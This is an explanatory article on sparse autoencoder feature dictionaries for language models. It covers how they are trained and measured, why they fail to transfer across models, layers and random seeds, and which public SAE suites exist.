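# Sparse autoencoder feature dictionaries: training, reuse and methods that do without them

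## What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the numbers computed inside a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite them as a sum of a few recognisable parts. The full list of parts is the SAE's feature dictionary. A good dictionary lets researchers see which concepts a model seems to be handling at each word of a text, turn a concept up or down, and trace how one leads to another. But a dictionary normally fits only one place inside one model, and most models have none. To interpret a particular model, researchers therefore have to find an existing dictionary for it, borrow one from a related model, train a new one, or use methods that don't need one.

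### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the larger Gemma 2 9B has 42. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Most current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list by itself. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as a plain addition:

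stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The list at any depth, called the residual stream, is the token's starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. Every layer reads from it, and the model's last matrix, the unembedding, turns its final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An SAE takes its activations from one place in the model, called its site, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of the MLP in layer 20.

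The individual numbers in an activation can be hard to interpret. There is some reason to expect each one to mean something inside an MLP, because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each of its inner numbers, called neurons, separately. There is much less reason to expect this in the residual stream. No single coordinate there has to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and end up with the same model. When researchers examined neurons in language models, most seemed to respond to several unrelated things, though some recent work disputes that MLP neurons are so hard to interpret.

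The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It holds that a network represents more features (concepts or properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, the presence of one feature makes others look slightly present too. This interference is a small problem if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features with two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest; when each was rare, it represented more than two, using overlapping directions. This demonstrates superposition in tiny networks, but it remains a hypothesis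 for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which individual neurons responded to several features even though there were no more features than neurons.

If features are directions, the next task is to find those directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to do this in a one-layer transformer and extracted many interpretable features. Less than a year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million units on OpenAI's GPT-4.

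### Encoder, decoder and latents

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a much longer list f, nearly all of it zeros. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. One entry of f, together with its weights, is a latent. Each latent has a direction for detecting it, which is its row of W_enc, and a direction for writing it back, which is its column of W_dec. The encoder multiplies the activation by the row to get a score, and the decoder adds up the columns, each scaled by how strongly its latent fired. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2, uses the word "latent" to distinguish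 the directions an SAE has learned from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. A latent may capture a feature, part of one, or a blend of several.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over billions of activations. In the original version the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all entries of f, weighted by λ. This sum is a substitute for the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Because the penalty grows with the size of each entry, the SAE also learns to underestimate how strongly latents are active.

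Two later designs avoid this. The TopK rule that Gao and colleagues adopted keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves only the squared error in the loss. The JumpReLU design that Lieberum and colleagues used gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly. That number has no usable gradient, so training uses an approximation. All of these designs learn without human labels or instructions about which features to find.

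### A dictionary with three directions

In a small example, each model activation has two numbers, and the SAE has three latents with directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the offsets are zero, and only one latent can be active per token.

For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3 for d1, 4 for d2, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for d3. The rule keeps the highest, so d3 fires at 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is an exact reconstruction. For the activation (3, 0), the scores are 3, 0 and 1.8, so d1 fires at 3 and the reconstruction is again exact. The first number is 3 in both activations, so someone reading only that number could not tell them apart.

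The activation (3, 4) is also exactly 3 × d1 + 4 × d2. The SAE chooses d3 over that pair only because it is limited to one latent, and that limit assumes the model's real features are sparse. If the assumption is wrong, an SAE can return a simple decomposition that has little to do with how the model works. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating its latents as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

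This autoencoder does not reconstruct every activation exactly. For (4, 3), the scores are 4, 3 and 4.8, so d3 fires and the decoder returns (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 1.96. Letting a second latent fire does not help this crude encoder. Given (3, 4), it would keep d3 at 5 and d2 at 4 and reconstruct the input as (3, 8), because it counts the overlap between the two directions twice. This is one reason to let the encoder learn its own weights.

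### Measuring a dictionary

Width and L0 are two of the figures used to describe most published SAEs. Width is the number of latents, which is three in the toy example and between about 16,000 and one million in Gemma Scope. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, typically between 20 and 200.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the total squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose the toy SAE receives the four activations (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). It reconstructs three of them exactly and (4, 3) with a squared error of 1.96. The average activation is (3, 3), and guessing it every time gives squared errors of 1, 1, 13 and 13, which add up to 28. The FVU is therefore 1.96 / 28 = 0.07, and the explained variance is 0.93. An FVU is hard to interpret without the L0, because an SAE can nearly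 always lower its error by activating more latents.

Cross-entropy recovered asks whether the lost part mattered to the model. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for next-token prediction: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. One measures it three times, with the model untouched (H_orig), with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation (H_SAE), and with the activation set to zero (H_0). The score, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it, amounts to

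(H_0 − H_SAE) / (H_0 − H_orig)

If the three losses were 2, 2.5 and 12, the score would be 9.5 / 10, or 95%.

The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE seem better than it is. Setting the residual stream to zero wrecks a model completely, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Scores are also hard to compare between sites, because everything that earlier layers pass on goes through the residual stream, and a small error there can do more damage than a large error in the output of a single MLP. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to report the plain increase in loss, H_SAE − H_orig.

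These figures don't measure whether the latents mean anything. An SAE with unlimited width could give every possible activation its own latent and score perfectly at an L0 of 1, yet explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built a suite of further tests, such as whether a single latent can pick out a known concept, and found that better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably lead to better results on them. Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that two should be dropped; on one, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. None of the six distinguished between SAEs as cleanly as reconstruction error. FVU and added loss are therefore solid measures of fidelity, but a practitioner who cares about meaning still has to look at the latents.

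### How latents get their labels

A newly trained latent consists of a number and two directions, with no description of what it stands for. To get one, researchers usually collect passages on which the latent fires and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of web text, showed an open model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 short passages per latent with the active tokens marked, and asked for a brief description. One latent fired on "return", "retreat", "circle back" and "regression", and its label began "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents.

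The pipeline then tests the label by having a model that sees only the label predict which new passages will activate the latent. The label's score is the share of predictions that are correct. In Chanin's audit, labels for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents scored about 0.84. *C²R*, a 2026 paper on SAE training, found that GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time when used as the predicting model, so it seems adequate to the task.

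The labelling model writes too narrow a label if it sees only the examples that activate a latent most strongly, but may write one that is too vague if it sees examples from every level of activation. Scoring can miss these errors. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a label covering every use of "stop" still scored highly under an older method that barely penalized false positives. Some latents have several meanings, and *SAGE* (2025) replaces single-pass labelling with an agent that proposes several explanations and tests each against the SAE. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a latent straight from its direction, and uses real activations to correct it.

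Other latents are easier to interpret by their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that had no simple pattern in its inputs but made the model produce words related to reputation when activated. One can label such a latent without the passages that activate it, by listing the vocabulary words whose scores its decoder direction raises or lowers most. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) classes this method as output-based. A label that predicts when a latent fires does not necessarily predict what happens when the latent is amplified.

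### Inspecting, steering and tracing

The simplest use of a feature dictionary is inspection. A researcher can run a text through the model, pass the activations through the encoder, and read the labels of the few dozen latents active at each token. They can also search the labels for a concept and look at where a matching latent fires. The website Neuronpedia offers both for many public dictionaries.

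Steering changes the model's behaviour by editing latent values. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for cats. Raising its value, running the decoder and replacing the original activation with the result pushes the model's output towards cats. A stricter test in *SAEBench* copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". If the dictionary separates concepts well, the model will then place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about the language of Parisians with "French". Because the reconstruction is never perfect, substituting it for the original activation also causes unintended changes, and a common remedy is to add the original reconstruction error back in.

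Tracing means working out which latents at one layer activate which latents at a later layer, until a chain connects the input to the predicted token. Ordinary SAEs make this difficult because they describe the activations before and after an MLP but not the non-linear step between them. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe the computation as well as the result. Researchers can then replace the MLPs with transcoders and trace through those.

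How far to trust such a trace depends on how closely the substitute matches the original model. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with transcoders that can write to several layers, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. To get an exact match on a given prompt, the researchers had to freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their original values and add a correction at each layer for what the transcoders missed. Those corrections have no labels, and the trace does not explain why the model attended to the tokens it did.

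## Why a dictionary fits one model and one layer

Inspection, steering and tracing all assume that the activations come from the same model and layer as the SAE's training data. Activations from elsewhere may have the wrong number of dimensions, use rotated coordinates, have a different scale, or represent different features. Some of these problems are much easier to fix than others, and only the wrong number of dimensions reliably produces an error message.

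### Activation length

Each row of an encoder has as many numbers as the activations it was trained on. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on six instruction-following models to study unsafe inputs. The activations had 1,536 numbers in Qwen2 1.5B, 2,816 in Gemma 4 26B, 2,880 in GPT-oss 20B, and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 8B. Running an encoder built for Llama 3 8B on an activation from GPT-oss 20B stops the program with an error because their lengths differ.

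The encoder trained on Llama also runs on an activation from Qwen3 8B, because the activation has the length the encoder expects. The user gets a list of active latents with Llama's labels attached. Similarly, an encoder trained on one layer of a model runs on activations from any other layer, because the residual stream has the same length at every layer.

### Rotated coordinates

Two models can behave identically and still hold different numbers in their residual streams. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this fact to compress models, and their proof is short. Let Q be a rotation matrix and Qᵀ the matrix that undoes it. Many transformers apply RMSNorm before each attention block and MLP, which divides the activation by its own size. A rotation does not change that size, so

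RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x)

Now edit the weights. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, so that W becomes QW; these are the token embeddings and the output matrices of attention and the MLPs. For every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, replace W with WQᵀ. The stream and its readers then work out as follows:

Qx + Q(block output) = Q(x + block output)

(WQᵀ)(Q RMSNorm(x)) = W RMSNorm(x)

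Every block receives the same input as before, and the model gives the same probabilities for every text. The only difference is that the stream holds Qx instead of x. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but one can fold those scales into the next matrix beforehand, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

In the two-number example from the previous section, a rotation by 90 degrees turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3). If the next layer reads the stream with the weights (0.6, 0.8), it gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 before the rotation. Rotating the weights the same way turns them into (−0.8, 0.6), and the layer gets (−0.8) × (−4) + 0.6 × 3 = 5 again.

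The old dictionary does worse on (−4, 3), where its scores are −4 for d1, 3 for d2 and 0 for d3. Only d2 fires, at 3, so the decoder returns (0, 3), which misses 16 of the 25 units of squared length, or 64%. The correct reading was d3 at 5, but the error can't be seen from the output.

The activation (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), which d2 reconstructs exactly by firing at 3. This is worse in a way, because the label is wrong but the error is zero. Across the four activations used earlier to compute the FVU, the squared errors are now 16, 9, 0 and 25. Their sum is 50, compared with 28 for always guessing the average, so the FVU rises from 0.07 to 1.79 and the explained variance is −0.79. Someone who knows the rotation can fix all of this by rotating the three directions too. For example, d3 becomes (−0.8, 0.6), fires at 5, and returns (−4, 3).

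In some models, fewer rotations leave the computation unchanged. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Rotating before LayerNorm gives the same result as rotating after it only if the rotation keeps that direction in place or flips it. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models in which a rotation generally does change the computation, because they normalise a block's output and rescale it coordinate by coordinate just before adding it to the stream.

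The neurons in an MLP can be reordered but not rotated, because of the non-linear function inside it. To align two independently trained transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore estimates one rotation-like matrix for the whole residual stream and a separate reordering of the neurons in each layer.

This proves that a rotated twin of a model can exist. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether training actually produces models that differ by a rotation, using nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, each trained from different random starting weights. An SAE from one copy had negative explained variance on another at every internal site tested. McCann then ran both copies on the same batch of text and computed the rotation that best mapped one set of activations onto the other. Applying that single matrix brought explained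 variance back to between 0.85 and 0.99, within 0.025 of what the SAE achieved on its own model.

This is good evidence for rotation in small models, but not yet in large ones. One of the paper's numbers is also hard to reconcile with its explanation. McCann describes the rotations as effectively random, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original. Yet before any correction, the decoder directions of SAEs from different copies had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The reconstruction test is more direct evidence because it measures whether the dictionary works.

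### Scale

An encoder score doubles when the activation doubles. A large activation can therefore produce a higher score for a latent than a smaller one whose direction matches the latent better, as *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out. Typical activation size differed by a factor of up to about 34 across the six models of Chen and colleagues.

Suppose the toy SAE fires every latent that scores above 4.5. For (3, 4) the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so only d3 fires. In a model with activations 34 times as large, the corresponding activation would be (102, 136). All three latents would fire, and the decoder would return (204, 272), twice the input. If the activations were 34 times smaller, nothing would fire. TopK is less sensitive to scale because it compares the scores with one another instead of with a threshold, but its learned offsets still depend on the scale of the activations it was trained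 on.

Activation size also affects training. The squared error grows with the square of activation size, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so a penalty weight that works for one model has almost no effect on a model with much larger activations. Chen and colleagues set the weight to 0.01 for four of their models, 3 for Gemma 4 and 300 or 700 for GPT-oss.

The layers of one model differ in scale too. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the average length of a residual-stream activation grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama over the five layers examined. This is the easiest mismatch to correct, since one can divide each layer's activations by their average length. *ReSAE* (2026) does this at every layer it covers, but still trains a separate SAE for each.

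### Content

Rotation and scale change how a feature appears in the activation values. Two models or layers can also have different features, and then no change of coordinates will make a dictionary trained on one fit the other.

Within one model the layers share a coordinate system, because each adds its output to the same stream. A direction that layer 5 writes is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it, which can easily happen. If the stream holds (3, 0) and the next layer adds (−3, 4), the result is (0, 4), so d1 has gone and d2 has appeared. A later layer can also add a direction that never occurred at the earlier layer, whose dictionary will have no latent for it. Towards the end of a model, the activation at the last token should mostly point towards the next word the model will produce. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* leaves out the final layers because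 they would reflect the answer being read out rather than the computation behind it.

It is hard to say how many features survive from one layer to the next. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs on adjacent layers with good results. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that the Google DeepMind team told them every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed, so some of the agreement may come from that shared seed.

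### Same model, same layer, different seed

The random seed has a large effect on which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

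The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more runs were compared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Agreement fell as the SAEs got wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

Many of the unshared latents have good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that other SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for those citations.

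A larger experiment had more encouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent recurred. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of those runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, and their labels were more likely to describe fragments of words. Removing a random sample of them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

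Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs occupy largely the same region of the activation space, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and new SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other 20 were crowded into a single plane, and a latent for one of those had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Each run found the plane but divided it up differently. This probably explains much of the disagreement between seeds, though not necessarily every unstable latent in a real model.

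A latent with a good label may not be stable across runs. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can get high labelling scores, but almost none of their latents recur from one run to the next.

### When the activations do not determine the answer

In theory, more data or better training might make the runs agree. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study when agreement is guaranteed. They call an SAE design nearly identifiable if any two independent training runs on unlimited data produce almost the same dictionary and latent values, ignoring order and sign.

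Even a fixed dictionary may not determine which latents fire on an input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any sufficiently accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that fires different latents on some inputs. The toy SAE has this problem if it can use two latents per token. It can then reconstruct (3, 4) exactly with either d3 alone or d1 and d2 together, and the two readings give different concepts.

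The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs usually end up with one. Another result shows that the data nearly determine both the dictionary and the latent values if the latents active on any two inputs point in nearly perpendicular directions, the reconstruction is accurate, and the latents occur in varied enough combinations. The toy dictionary doesn't meet the first condition because d3 leans towards both d1 and d2. A modified TopK SAE that allows negative values, among other changes, was more stable than the standard version and had a lower reconstruction error.

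### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first. These massive activations are one source of disagreement, and they affect the latents that a researcher is most likely to look at. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models and found that massive activations caused between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance in the middle layers to lie along a single direction.

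An SAE could represent that direction with one latent, but TopK doesn't favour this. For example, the activation (10, 0) can be produced by one latent with direction (1, 0) firing at 10, or by two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) each firing at 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so if the limit allows both latents, the two solutions score the same, and each seed produces its own set of partial directions. An L1 penalty would favour the single latent because its total activation is 10 rather than 12.5.

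These partial latents look very important because removing one of the pair leaves (5, −3.75) or (5, 3.75), which is badly wrong. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much the model's loss rose without them, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite for stable latents in general, but the results are compatible because partial latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random sample would contain few of them.

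The same dominant direction inflates explained variance. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Among public dictionaries, the distortion was small in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and about twofold in Gemma Scope 2. It was very large in Qwen Scope unless extreme activations were excluded, as they were in training.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, excluding latents that align with that direction from the ranking works nearly as well. But agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the failures at the top of the ranking but not the general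 disagreement between seeds.

### Atomic features

The most encouraging evidence came in October 2026, when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg published *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed, "atomic" features. Under this assumption, they prove that an SAE with the right sparsity and near-optimal error will recover the most common features, and that a wider SAE will recover more. The proof requires, among other conditions, that no feature always occurs with another, though a further theorem covers narrow features that occur only alongside a broader one.

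If this is right, the latents of a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. Broad features sometimes vanished at medium widths, where narrower ones replaced them, and returned at the largest. This no longer happened when the smaller SAEs could use more latents per text, so too tight a limit may have caused it.

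These results only appear to contradict Paulo and Belrose's, because the studies addressed different questions. All of the studies counted a cosine similarity of 0.7 as a match.

| Study | Activations | Latents per SAE | Share of latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | 30% in a second run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,000 | 42% in a second run |
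| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, middle layers | 2,000 to 33,000 | 44–68% in another run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,000 | About 75% in another run, on average |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | 4,000 | About 70% in every wider SAE |

Dictionary width probably explains much of the gap. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900. Even if all of these appeared in a 131,000-latent dictionary with every seed, they would make up only 2% of it, and the other latents could change each time. Frequency also seems to matter. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist, and Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often tended to appear in all their runs, though with many exceptions. A plausible explanation is that a core of common features is learned in almost every run, while the many rare ones are split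 up differently in each.

That remains a conjecture for residual streams, the activations that most people want to interpret. They differ from an embedding model's output, and Peng and colleagues name them as the natural next test. Even when two latents match in direction, they are not guaranteed to have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched latents changes a vision model's output in the same way, and reports that this holds for more pairs at layer 11 than at layer 6.

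Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models. The models' activations have different lengths, 3,072 and 4,096, so the team matched latents by when they fired instead of by direction. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each SAE had a partner in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7, including latents for trade tariffs and source code comments. Different models therefore seem to share some content, but matches for about 8% of latents are far from a common dictionary.

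### The training text

A latent that never fires on the training text doesn't reduce the error, so an SAE can learn only features that occur in its training text. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs for the same model on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, a standard method of finding the main directions in data, at most 15% matched. Changing the text can therefore replace half or more of an SAE's dictionary, though a different random seed might account for some of that change.

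Training an SAE on text unfamiliar to the model also seems to make the dictionary less stable. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs with different random seeds on Pythia 2.8B, a model without instruction training. The two SAEs shared 29% of their latents when trained on text generated by the model itself, 22% with the Alpaca instruction dataset and 13% with FLAN, another instruction dataset. In the smaller Pythia 1.4B the figures were 71%, 71% and 61%, so the choice of model made more difference than the choice of text. The model's own text was no better than ordinary web text on Llama 3.1 8B, where agreement was about 9% with the model's own text and 9–11% with two large, mostly web-based collections. These SAEs were trained on only 150 million tokens, which may partly explain the low agreement. For most purposes, broad web text looks like a reasonable default.

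### What really requires new training

An SAE can only accept activations with the same dimension as those it was trained on, unless a learned map converts them first. A map cannot add a latent for a feature the dictionary never learned, so representing that feature requires training new latents.

Correcting for an unknown rotation also requires fitting, but with far fewer parameters than an SAE has. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the rotation matrix has about 17 million entries, while an SAE with 131,000 latents has more than a billion weights. McCann computed the matrix directly from a single batch. Correcting for a difference in overall scale requires only one number.

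Training a separate SAE for each layer of each model is mostly a convention. Some researchers train a single SAE on several layers or use small adapters to transfer a dictionary to another model. A fine-tuned model starts out in the same coordinates as the original, so the original's dictionary may still work on it.

Treating one training run as the dictionary for a layer is also only a convention. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and after brief further training got an SAE that reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one. When only one run is available, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) shows that six statistics from that run, which take little compute, predict which latents of a TopK SAE are stable. The best single predictor is crowding, with latents that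 have many close neighbours more likely to be stable than isolated ones.

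## How many public dictionaries exist and how to choose one

Thousands of SAEs have been published, so it makes sense to check for one on the same model and site before training a new one. But most belong to a few model families, and the total depends on what one counts as a dictionary.

### Counting releases, models, SAEs and latents

Decode Research's *SAELens* is an open-source library for training SAEs and loading published ones. Its page for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B lists two releases, each with one SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, and each SAE has 81,920 latents. The same material can be counted as one model, two releases, 128 SAEs or about 10.5 million latents. On Neuronpedia it is part of a single release, because Neuronpedia groups SAEs by project and a release there usually contains everything that goes with one paper.

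In mid-October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases, 40 models and more than 50 million searchable "latents/vectors". Judging by their titles, about 23 of the releases consist of SAEs. The others offer other tools, such as transcoders, attention viewers and steering directions. Releases also range in size from a single SAE to thousands, so the number of releases doesn't indicate how many SAEs are available.

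Of the 40 models Neuronpedia lists, between 31 and 36 have dictionaries. Base and chat versions count separately, so Gemma 3 alone accounts for ten entries. Thirty models clearly match an SAE release. Six more (five sizes of Qwen3, and Qwen3.5 4B) belong to families with SAE releases, but the listing doesn't show which sizes those releases cover. At least one of the Qwen3 models must have an SAE, because one release is called "Qwen3 SAEs". No SAE release seems to fit the last four (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 27B, CircuitGPT-Python and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B), so Neuronpedia probably includes them for other tools. Of all 40 entries, 30 are versions of Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

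The four largest suites contained about 3,400 individual SAEs by May 2026, counting each combination of model version, site, layer and width once. This is a lower limit on the number of public SAEs, because it excludes the many smaller releases and the variants that differ only in L0 or random seed.

The figure of 50 million latents is both too high and too low. It includes vectors that don't come from SAEs, but it leaves out most of the latents that anyone can download. Google's Gemma Scope 2, for example, covers all 188 layers of five base models at three sites, with widths of 16,384 and 262,144. That makes

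188 × 3 × (16,384 + 262,144) ≈ 157 million latents

before one counts the chat versions, the other widths or the L0 variants. Far fewer distinct features stand behind this number, since the same concept can have a latent at many layers and in every width. Some searchable latents also have no label. For one latent of Gemma 4 31B, Neuronpedia displays only "No Explanations Found".

Hugging Face, the site where most developers upload their weights, has a tag for SAEs in the SAELens format. Counting the tagged uploads would not show how many SAEs are public, because one upload can hold one SAE or hundreds. Chanin's test upload for Gemma 2 2B, *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, lists four SAEs that appear to be snapshots of one training run. Other uploads use different libraries and may not have the tag.

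### The main suites

The largest suites come from three organisations, and each suite covers every layer of at least one model. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) in July 2024, and a team at Fudan University released *Llama Scope* (2024) for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B that October. Google DeepMind then covered the next Gemma generation with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), and Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for seven of its own models. For larger models there are mostly single SAEs, such as the one the interpretability company Goodfire published for Llama 3.3 70B.

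The last column of this table ignores L0 variants.

| Suite | Date | Models | Sites | Layers | Width | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B base; 9B chat | Residual stream, attention, MLP | All in 2B and 9B base; three in the others | 16K to 1M | About 430 |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B base | Residual stream, attention, MLP | All 32 | 32K and 128K | 192, plus 64 transcoders |
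| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B chat | Residual stream | Layer 50 of 80 | 65K | 1 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | Residual stream, attention, MLP | All | 16K to 1M | About 2,400 |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 base models; Qwen3.5 27B chat | Residual stream | All | 32K to 128K | 360 |
| Olmo 3 32B SAE | May 2026 | Olmo 3 32B base | Residual stream | Layer 32 of 64 | 131K | 1 |
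| Gemma 4 SAEs | June 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B | Residual stream | Selected | 65K to 131K | At least 5 |

Counting L0 variants separately would raise the total to 544 SAEs for Qwen-Scope and more than 5,000 for Gemma Scope 2. A release that covers "all layers" may not have every width at every layer. In Gemma Scope 2, each layer has SAEs with 16K and 262K latents, but only four layers per model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, have the full range of widths. Only the residual stream has SAEs with a million latents.

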